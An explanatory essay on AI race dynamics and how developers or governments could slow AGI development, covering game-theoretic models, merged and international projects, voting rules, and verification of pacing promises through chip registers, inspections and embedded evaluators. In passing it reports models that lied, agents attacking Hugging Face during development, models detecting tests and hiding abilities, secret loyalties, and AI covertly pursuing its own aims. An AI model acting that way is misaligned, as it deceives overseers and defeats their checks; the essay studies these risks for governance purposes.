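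Faster monitoring can make matters worse when trust is low. At a trust level of about 8.3 percent, rational firms can both stop immediately if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again.

The speed of news about a rival's progress matters because two firms can coordinate a stop in two ways. Both can stop at an agreed time without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Quick news undermines this, because a firm can keep racing briefly, see whether its rival really stopped, and then follow with little loss. If both reason this way, neither stops. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and count on the other to follow, and quick news makes this safer. At intermediate speeds, news arrives fast enough to tempt firms to wait but too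 slowly to make going first worthwhile.

Even if rival firms could see each other's progress instantly, this could not replace trust. At 8.3 percent, two rational firms would still have up to a 30 percent chance of racing forever.

### When rivals learn how strong they are

Knowledge of capabilities generally made the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which assumes that the slightest lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology.

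Each state again has a given capability and gives up some performance for safety. But if state 1 performs better than state 2 by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 2, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance of winning, and when m is 10, it gives 88 percent. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as the older one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for something that works, and high when the new technology is a new version of an existing one.

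Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, and two that learn they are close drop most of their precautions. For states that regard losing as no better than a disaster, the model implies these probabilities of disaster when m = 10:

| Capability gap the states discover | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 18% |

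When m = 2, two states that are exactly level take full precautions, because luck matters so much that cutting corners does little to help either of them win. The probability of disaster is therefore zero.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless the race is highly decisive, it is safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, averaged over all the gaps in capability that states might discover. One reason, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that public knowledge keeps a state from wrongly believing it is behind and starting a dangerous race to catch up.

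The Manhattan Project shows the harm that overestimating a rival can do. Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

However, discovering a large gap does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state avoids the technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model's results, a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. News that a rival is far ahead could therefore make one government more cautious but lead a more hostile one to take greater risks.

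Frontier AI is probably nearer the decisive end as long as developers make progress by applying more computing power to known methods, and further from it if progress comes to depend on a new idea. The leading American companies are also only a few months apart. Both points suggest that knowing each other's capabilities in detail could make their race worse, although nobody has measured m for AI.

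### Seeing strength and seeing conduct

The models give different results mainly because they differ in what rivals can see and when. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each party learns at most how strong its rival is and cannot respond to what the rival does.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms know that they started level. Each firm learns what its rival has done since then only after a lag, and can then change its own speed. Visibility helps in this case because each firm can hold back on the condition that the other does too.

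Fudenberg and Koh's two papers differ in how much a firm can lose by slowing down first. A firm that can speed up again loses little if its rival doesn't follow, as long as it finds out quickly. A firm that can never restart could lose much more, so it has more reason to wait for proof. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat of resuming could then make earlier stops possible, but also longer races.

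Developers trying to slow down benefit most from seeing what a rival is doing now, such as whether it is training a larger model. Knowing exactly how strong its models are is less useful and may be harmful. These kinds of information are hard to separate, because a sudden jump in capability may be the only sign that a rival has been racing. Still, a developer could let others confirm how much computing power it uses for training without showing them its test results.

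Laboratory evidence doesn't yet show which of these views is right. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* responded to what their rivals had just done and, less clearly, to being behind. But the groups differed only in the maximum risk they faced. A more direct test would show some players only their rival's choices and others only their rival's position.

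### What outsiders can see in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh say they study a lag because developers' internal models can be well ahead of the ones they have released. They cite a pilot assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the risks from companies' internal use of AI agents in February and March 2026. METR published it on May 19, seven weeks after that period ended. A developer that started racing at the beginning of February would have been racing for 15 weeks by then.

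Anthropic delayed releasing Mythos by four months, which is roughly as long as the leads between the main American companies. A developer can still inform rivals during such a delay by describing the model or letting outsiders test it. If it does neither, its rivals could be comparing themselves with a model it has already replaced.

Published test scores give rivals a fair idea of how strong released models are. Rivals know less about how developers use their models internally, and much of what they know comes from the developers' own statements. For example, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for further research. To check this, a rival would need to know when training finished and what Anthropic's staff did with the model over the next two weeks.

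Anthropic's October filing gave rivals a reason to believe in its pretraining delay, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But the filing gave them no way to see whether the company was keeping to the delay, or how much progress it was making through the smaller experiments in the meantime.

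## Would a single project be able to go more slowly?

If all developers worked in one project, they would not have to watch each other. The project could slow down with a single decision, and it could use its whole lead over outsiders to do so. Separate developers need an agreement, enough trust to join it, and a way to check that the others are keeping it.

Suppose the five leading American developers are nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If they merged, the head of the project could order a nine-month pause before China caught up. If they stay separate, they can wait that long only if all five agree and comply, which requires each to judge whether it can trust the other four, making twenty judgements in all. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralised power, acknowledges that decentralised development may make high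 safety standards harder to coordinate.

### Being able to slow down, and wanting to

If the head of any project has an even chance of being cautious, a single project would slow down half the time. Five projects whose heads decided independently would all slow down only about 3 percent of the time.

But governments would not choose the head of a national AGI project at random. They are most likely to merge companies to beat a rival, and they would probably appoint people in a hurry. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that a project founded to beat China could find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even if it had a larger lead. One reader who replied to Forethought's note expected the Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

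A developer without rivals may still accept far more danger than the public would. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist interested only in profit takes on a 44 percent chance of disaster before stopping.

Merging may not end the rivalry either, because teams inside one project can race each other. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of keeping several centres of AI development, adds that control of the only project would be a huge prize, and that ruthless people are often best at winning such prizes.

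Still, the ability to stop has some value. If researchers in a single project saw early signs that a model was secretly pursuing aims of its own, they could study the problem before going further, without worrying about a competitor getting ahead. Anyone who wanted the project to stop would also have fewer people to persuade.

### Merging the Western projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is mostly about the United States. It defines development as centralised when only one project does pretraining. The government could merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leader. Either option would require heavy government involvement. American competition law normally works against monopolies, so companies could hardly centralise development by themselves.

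Merging the projects has less benefit if the government could restrain separate companies by regulation. A merger would also remove some of the ways competition improves safety. Rival companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

Merging could also lengthen the American lead over China, because the project could pool the companies' chips. Suppose that the American companies would reach seriously dangerous AI in 12 months at their present speed, and that China is nine months behind them. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, five equal companies that merged would go about 2.2 times as fast as each did before.

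| | Americans reach the danger point after | China reaches it after | Longest American wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies that agree to wait | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| Merged project, China's speed unchanged | 5.4 months | 21 months | 15.6 months |
| Merged project, China 25% faster | 5.4 months | 16.8 months | 11.4 months |
| Merged project, China 50% faster | 5.4 months | 14 months | 8.6 months |

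If China's speed doesn't change, merging doesn't extend the 21 months before China reaches the danger point. It only lets the Americans spend more of those months studying nearly dangerous models. This is useful if researchers learn the most about alignment from strong models, but it relies on a project that has just doubled its speed to stop in time.

China might well respond by speeding up. If it went 25 percent faster, the merged project could still wait longer than the separate companies, but it would have to use or lose its lead four months sooner. If China went 46 percent faster, the merged project would have no more time to wait than the separate companies. If China stole the merged project's model, the project could have no time to wait.

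Forethought also mentions that China might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A 2025 paper co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argues that rivals would take hostile countermeasures rather than accept lasting inferiority, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025). *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that a nuclear power that fears a takeover might even launch a pre-emptive strike.

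Many of those who replied to Forethought doubted that a merged project would be faster. One blamed centralisation for decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion, saying that a faction that favoured one expensive type of reactor won most of the funding and left too little for the alternatives. Another answered that fusion researchers had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle whether merging speeds up work, because there was hardly any earlier Western work on a bomb to merge.

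If merging slowed AGI development through bureaucracy, some readers would see this as its main advantage. One Forethought author disagreed, because bureaucracy also slows safety work and makes a project less competent. I think this is right, and a slowdown that nobody controls is also much less useful than being able to stop at a chosen moment.

### Security and power

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and more money and government help to protect them. Forethought thinks a single project's model would be harder to steal, but that thieves would try harder, and perhaps sooner, because it would be a more attractive target. A very large project might even be easier to infiltrate than several small ones. In one author's example, a government merges three companies of 100 employees each into a project that it expands to 1,000 people.

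A reader illustrated the opposite view with numbers. Suppose spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the spies must divide their efforts, and their chance against each falls to 33 percent. But they need to succeed only once, and their chance of succeeding at least once is 70 percent. One of the authors replied that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as one, and expected the American government to be able to protect two to five projects to level 4, and maybe level 5, of the five-level security scale.

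Forethought is most worried about the concentration of power. A single project would make a coup easier for several reasons. With no competitors, fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind it. It would work more closely with the government than several companies could. Its staff would also find it easier to build in what Forethought calls secret loyalties, where the AI covertly serves its developers or a small group.

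Checks and balances could reduce these dangers, but Forethought has seen no plan that looks robust enough. A powerful project could drop a rule about sharing its models, but a company that has to compete can't simply decide to stop.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is probably harmful because it concentrates power. It thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It says it could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain separate companies, if China is unable to speed up, or if only a single project would be secure enough.

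The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who puts it much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in return for less racing. One of the researchers replied that even then the case for merging is unclear, because merging could intensify the race with China.

### How many attempts at AGI are too many?

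In the longest exchange about the note, one reader compared each new AGI project to a draw from an urn of safe and unsafe AIs. If one unsafe AI can cause a catastrophe that safe ones cannot prevent, the world should make as few draws as possible, even if nobody is racing.

An author answered that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a method of alignment, or by producing experimental evidence of danger strong enough to make everyone more careful. If five projects each had an independent 40 percent chance of solving alignment, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but a 1 percent chance that all five did. A single project would have a 40 percent chance. Whether five projects are better than one therefore depends on whether a single success is enough.

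The reader doubted that developers would share the method, because doing so would give competitors valuable secrets. In 2025 the reader also pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the reader, kept using them because they were so capable. This weakens the argument that competition rewards safety.

The author accepted some of this and had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six. The reasoning about trust supports preferring two to six, because each project must judge whether it can trust every other. Two projects that want to slow down together need two such judgements, whereas six need thirty. Two projects are also enough for each to expose the other's misconduct.

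A government could control the pace without merging the companies. Forethought suggests that companies might need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models. Another proposal in the replies would let one project do all the pretraining and safety assessment, and ban it from doing anything else. More than five companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. The project would set the pace of pretraining but would have no products or profits that it could use to gain power. However, the companies might still make the models considerably more capable through further training, so the rule would have to cover that training too.

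### The voting rule sets the pace

The pace of a joint project depends on how its partners vote. Suppose three partners are considering a risky step, such as training a much larger model. One wants to wait 24 months, another 12 and the third 3. Each will consent once its own waiting time has passed.

| Rule for taking the step | Wait |
|---|---|
| All three partners must consent | 24 months |
| A majority must consent | 12 months |
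| Any partner may act alone | 3 months |

With more partners, the project goes ahead as soon as enough of them are ready. If four out of six have to consent, it goes ahead when the fourth most impatient partner is ready. Under a majority rule, a partner that holds more than half of the weighted votes can decide alone how long the project waits.

The length of the wait depends as much on the default as on the share of votes required. If the step goes ahead at 3 months unless all three partners vote to delay it, requiring unanimity gives the shortest wait instead of the longest.

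Unanimous consent is in theory the most cautious rule, but it lets any partner, even one with no worries about safety, withhold its consent until the others offer it money or a larger share of the project. A partner that expects to lose every vote on timing also has a good reason to leave.

### Leaving with the staff, the chips or the model

Suppose the impatient partner can leave on the first day, rebuild, and take the step alone. If it leaves with its staff, its chips and a copy of the model's weights, rebuilding might take only 4 months. The unanimity rule then no longer guarantees a wait of 24 months, because the partner can take the step after 4 months whatever the others decide. If it can take only what its staff remember, rebuilding might take 18 months. A majority's decision to wait 12 months would then hold, but the unanimity rule could enforce a wait of at most 18 months.

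The partner may not have to leave to get its way. The others might agree to go ahead after 4 months to keep it in the project, where they have some say over safety. A voting rule therefore can't make an impatient partner wait longer than it would outside the project.

Partners can make leaving slower and more expensive. They could require long notice, let the project own the chips, place the data centres in several countries, and make a departing partner forfeit its investment. They could also ban one another from training frontier models elsewhere.

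The weights are harder to keep in place, because anyone with access can copy them. One remedy is to encrypt them and divide the key among the partners. In a method called Shamir's secret sharing, the key is a number, and the project picks a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each partner receives one point on the curve. With nine partners and a polynomial curve of degree five, any six points are enough to work out the curve and so the key, while five reveal nothing about the key. A partner who left with the encrypted file could not decrypt it alone. The project normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, though, so whoever controls the data centre might be able to copy them then.

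Knowledge is the hardest thing to keep inside a joint project. Researchers who return home remember which methods worked, and a government could use the joint project to learn what its own secret project needs. One person who replied to Forethought asked whether governments would ever put more effort into the shared project than into their secret ones.

### An international project with an American majority

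Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a detailed plan for a joint project. It takes Intelsat, the international organisation that once ran much of the world's satellite communication, as its model. The note's author tentatively prefers such a project to three alternatives:

| Compared with | Possible advantages | Possible disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
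| A government project run by the US alone | Limits any one country's power, looks more legitimate, may have a larger lead because countries pool resources | More bureaucracy, which could lead to falling behind or to dangerous mistakes, and more parties that could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time for safety, better security | Concentrated power, less innovation |
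| A global project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, less likely to include China, which could mean racing or conflict |

The nine founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

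Countries outside the project that also kept to this limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of its models. The others would lose all AI-related trade. This is meant to make holding out less attractive, but it would have little effect on a country that expected to gain far more from its own AGI.

The plan would speed up AI development at first. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down or stop later. The author would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over its development. As with a merged American project, the plan's success would then depend on whether the partners actually stop.

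The voting rules give the US most of the control over that decision. It would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for the simple majority that ordinary matters require. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting a training run. The US could apparently start one alone, though it would have to follow a safety policy that needs approval from two thirds of the votes. Its partners could therefore delay a new model's deployment much more easily than its training.

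Even the two-thirds rule might not bind the US. Companies could buy equity in the project but would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent for sale to newcomers, and only countries' shares counted, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, slightly more than two thirds. The only check would then be the founders' separate consent, which the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out. The author expects many of the details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to correct.

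The plan would also give leaders of every founding country access to physical switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the US. Any founder could stop the project, so in principle the most cautious one could set the pace. But the switches are meant to prevent an American takeover, and a country that used one to win an argument about timing might destroy the partnership.

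Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, offers a milder alternative in case the US refuses. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. This would give the partners only a weak means of slowing the project. By the square-root rule, a partner that destroyed a tenth of the chips would slow it by about 5 percent. If the other partners owned half the chips and destroyed them all, the US could continue at about 71 percent of the former speed. The US, which the rules most need to restrain, is also the partner that could most easily continue without the others.

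The author suggests that joining would let the US share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also press the US to join by threatening to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. These threats would be more credible if governments believed that AGI was close and would quickly lead to superintelligence. The author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

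### Other consortiums, and three precedents

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. That would solve the problem of holdouts by definition. Their proposal left open how to make the moratorium politically possible.

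The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a looser coalition, according to one of the replies to Forethought. Its members would coordinate to develop several AGIs, training them at the same time on their own computers. No single project would hold all the power, but each member would still have what it needed to leave the coalition.

When a reader asked why there shouldn't be one global project, a Forethought author replied that the case for combining the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging the American ones, because the US government can regulate its own companies but no regulator has authority over both countries. The author also thought a joint project very unlikely, and the two governments' current talks are about far more modest steps.

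Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for starting a joint project. A small group of countries founded it in 1964 under a temporary agreement, with the US holding about 61 percent. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. Forethought's plan copies this sequence, with a final settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI could give the country that controls it an advantage that satellites never gave the US, and that country may see no reason to give up power in a later negotiation.

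The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did Intelsat little harm, but a second AGI project would limit how long the first could wait.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, is evidence that states can share expensive equipment for decades. Each member state has one vote in its council, however much it pays. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and the laboratory kept operating. A state that left a joint AI project could take a copy of the model with it, which isn't possible with a particle accelerator. CERN also publishes its results and does no military work, so its members have little to fear from one another's access.

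The members of Intelsat wanted satellites and the members of CERN wanted accelerators, so neither organisation had to restrain itself. Their success is little evidence of whether partners would hold back from building artificial general intelligence if some of them badly wanted to finish it.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the US proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The US would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

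Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. If the Soviet Union had accepted, it would have stopped its own programme while its rival still had the bomb. A developer that is behind in AI could object to a leader's proposal for the same reason. But one failed negotiation at the start of the Cold War doesn't show that joint control is impossible, and today no country would have to surrender a finished AGI.

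### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Companies could also end a race by joining the leader when AGI is near. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to join a safety-conscious leader that shares its values. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

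Suppose the leading project is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the next developer. If OpenAI joins it, the leader can wait nine months instead of three without being overtaken, and it gains OpenAI's staff and chips for safety work. Because OpenAI is no longer competing, it doesn't have to trust a competitor to slow down, though it does have to trust the leader with AGI. If the next developer is only four months behind the leader, OpenAI's joining adds just one month, so this arrangement works best when few other developers are close.

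The trigger is hard to apply because somebody has to estimate another company's chance of success from incomplete information, and OpenAI can always argue that it is ahead itself. If every company made the same promise, each might also race harder in the middle stages to become the one the others join.

OpenAI does not appear to have acted on the promise, and it is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). They do not include the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the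 five principles guide its work. The charter, which includes the promise, was still on its website that month.

By the end of November, OpenAI was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for several competing companies, on the grounds that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the statement rejects a race with a sole winner and calls for shared safety standards, so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Companies would need some way to know that the others were following these standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

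## How could a promise to slow down be checked?

Outsiders can check a promise only if keeping it looks different from breaking it. A company that promises to "develop AI carefully" gives its rivals nothing to look for. A promise to train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations before June is easier to check, because a run of that size occupies roughly 100,000 chips for months. Rivals also need to detect a breach quickly. In much of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a promise holds only if rivals learn of a breach before a critical lag has passed.

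### What a promise could limit

| What the promise limits | How well it tracks the pace | How easy it is to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Well at first, but worse as methods improve | Easiest, because large runs need many chips and a lot of power |
| Use of AI in AI research | Very well, if AI now drives much of the progress | Hard, because it resembles ordinary use of a model |
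| Internal deployment | Fairly well, and earlier than release does | Requires access to the company's own logs |
| Capabilities of finished models | Most directly, but only after the fact | Fairly easy, if the model performs normally in tests |

Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. If he is right, limiting the use of AI in research matters most, though training runs are still the easiest thing to inspect.

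According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a developer's declared activity is what the developer claims and that the developer has no large undeclared activity. Even a method that does the first job perfectly can be useless for the second.

### Registers of chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose concrete limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty goes well beyond pacing. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades.

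| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it.

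Countries would have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) They would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster below the limit could hardly carry out a banned run.

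A breach might appear as a missing chip, or as an unregistered building that draws as much power as a data centre. Checking paperwork alone could take 90 days to reveal a breach, whereas on-site inspectors or cameras might detect missing chips within days. But the inspected country has to reveal where its computing power is, which gives a hostile rival a list of targets.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could start at the factory and use a method listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer along the supply chain.

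Undeclared sites are the main weakness of a register. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find a site with the time its chips would need, at the speed they assume for H100s:

| Chips at the site | Chance of finding it | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 117 days | 320 years |
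| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 117 days |

The table shows that a single site small enough to escape notice would need decades to exceed 10²⁷ operations, the point at which training runs need approval in Forethought's plan for a joint project. But a hidden site of 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI team's much lower limit in under two weeks. A promise to slow down at the frontier is therefore much easier to check than a promise to halt far below it, at least until better methods make smaller runs dangerous.

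### Records that inspectors can test against the hardware

A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. To check that, inspectors could combine several methods that Baker and colleagues describe:

1. The operator declares each job and keeps records of the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.
2. Inspectors estimate how much work the chips really did, using power meters or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and compare it with the declared total.
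3. They rerun parts of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and see whether the results match.

If a developer has falsified 1 percent of the segments in its records and inspectors rerun 300 segments at random, they have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one false segment. They will catch the falsification only if the rerun exposes it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

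Meters also have a margin of error. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error of 1 percent could hide the work of 100 chips. According to the table above, 100 chips are enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in four months, but far too few for one of 10²⁷.

Continuous monitoring would reveal a breach within hours or days, either because some computing work matched no declared job or because rerunning a declared job gave a different result. But these checks would expose the developer's most valuable secrets. Under the draft treaty, a developer that wants to exceed 10²² operations must hand over all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all its data. The inspectors may not take any data away, but they can remember what they read. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve the run in writing.

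Baker and colleagues would rather do the comparison on devices that both sides have examined, without exposing the model. They expect that checks inside the chips, or attached to them, could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues seem more optimistic, because they think their treaty could work technically if governments adopted it immediately. But they would start with on-site inspectors and have operators switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. This approach is expensive but depends less on new technology.

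### Evaluators with an employee's access

Inspectors who watch only the hardware may not be able to tell whether a company is using its new model to serve customers or to design the next one. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with ongoing access like an employee's. He calls them the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

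If Anthropic broke its promise of a 14-day wait by starting a research job with its new model on the third day, an evaluator with access to the logs could spot it the same day. The company would show nearly everything to a few outsiders, but they would only need to tell its rivals whether it had kept the promise.

The first arrangements are much more limited. OpenAI began working with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. All four pilots concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, and their announced tasks don't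 include checking how fast OpenAI is developing AI.

The pilot's terms would also make such a check difficult. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a rival reading the public report would learn nothing about the models it most needs to know about. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

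In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that Apollo's team may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement gives them less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised.

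The terms for Apollo and Transluce allow both to state publicly what limited their work, which helps rivals a lot. If an evaluator reported that the company had refused to share its training schedule, competitors could consider that when judging whether it was keeping its promise to slow down.

A rival also has to believe the evaluator. Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for its pilot, but it approves the staff Transluce sends. Companies could reassure each other by choosing each other's evaluators, though fear of leaks makes this hard. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators from working at two laboratories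 at once. A ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent one team from checking that two companies were keeping the same promise.

### Tests before release

Tests of a finished model reveal few secrets, because the tester can question the model without seeing how the company trained it. If the company has agreed to a ceiling on capabilities, a score above that ceiling is a breach. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, Amodei wants to make such tests mandatory for several dangers, including automated AI research, and to let a government agency block models that fail.

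Testing a model at release comes late for checking a promise to slow down, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem in time. Apollo Research also warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. If a model hid some of its abilities during a test, its developer would appear to be progressing more slowly than it was.

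### Staff who report breaches

Hundreds of people may know about a secret training run. Suppose 200 do, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because a breach may involve only a few loyal people.

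An insider might send a report on the first day or never. The report might include an instruction to start a training run early, or only describe one. A confidential channel to an inspector exposes fewer trade secrets than a leak to the press. The draft treaty includes such channels and protects the people who use them.

Staff don't decide independently, however, because one dismissal can frighten all of them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would weaken the check whichever account is right.

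### Better algorithms and ambiguous research

Any limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping capabilities constant would mean lowering the treaty's 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for single chips. Algorithms can also improve suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power.

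One response is to keep lowering the limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that chips report their use to an international agency, which could reduce the permitted amount as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI team's treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States or China could veto the change.

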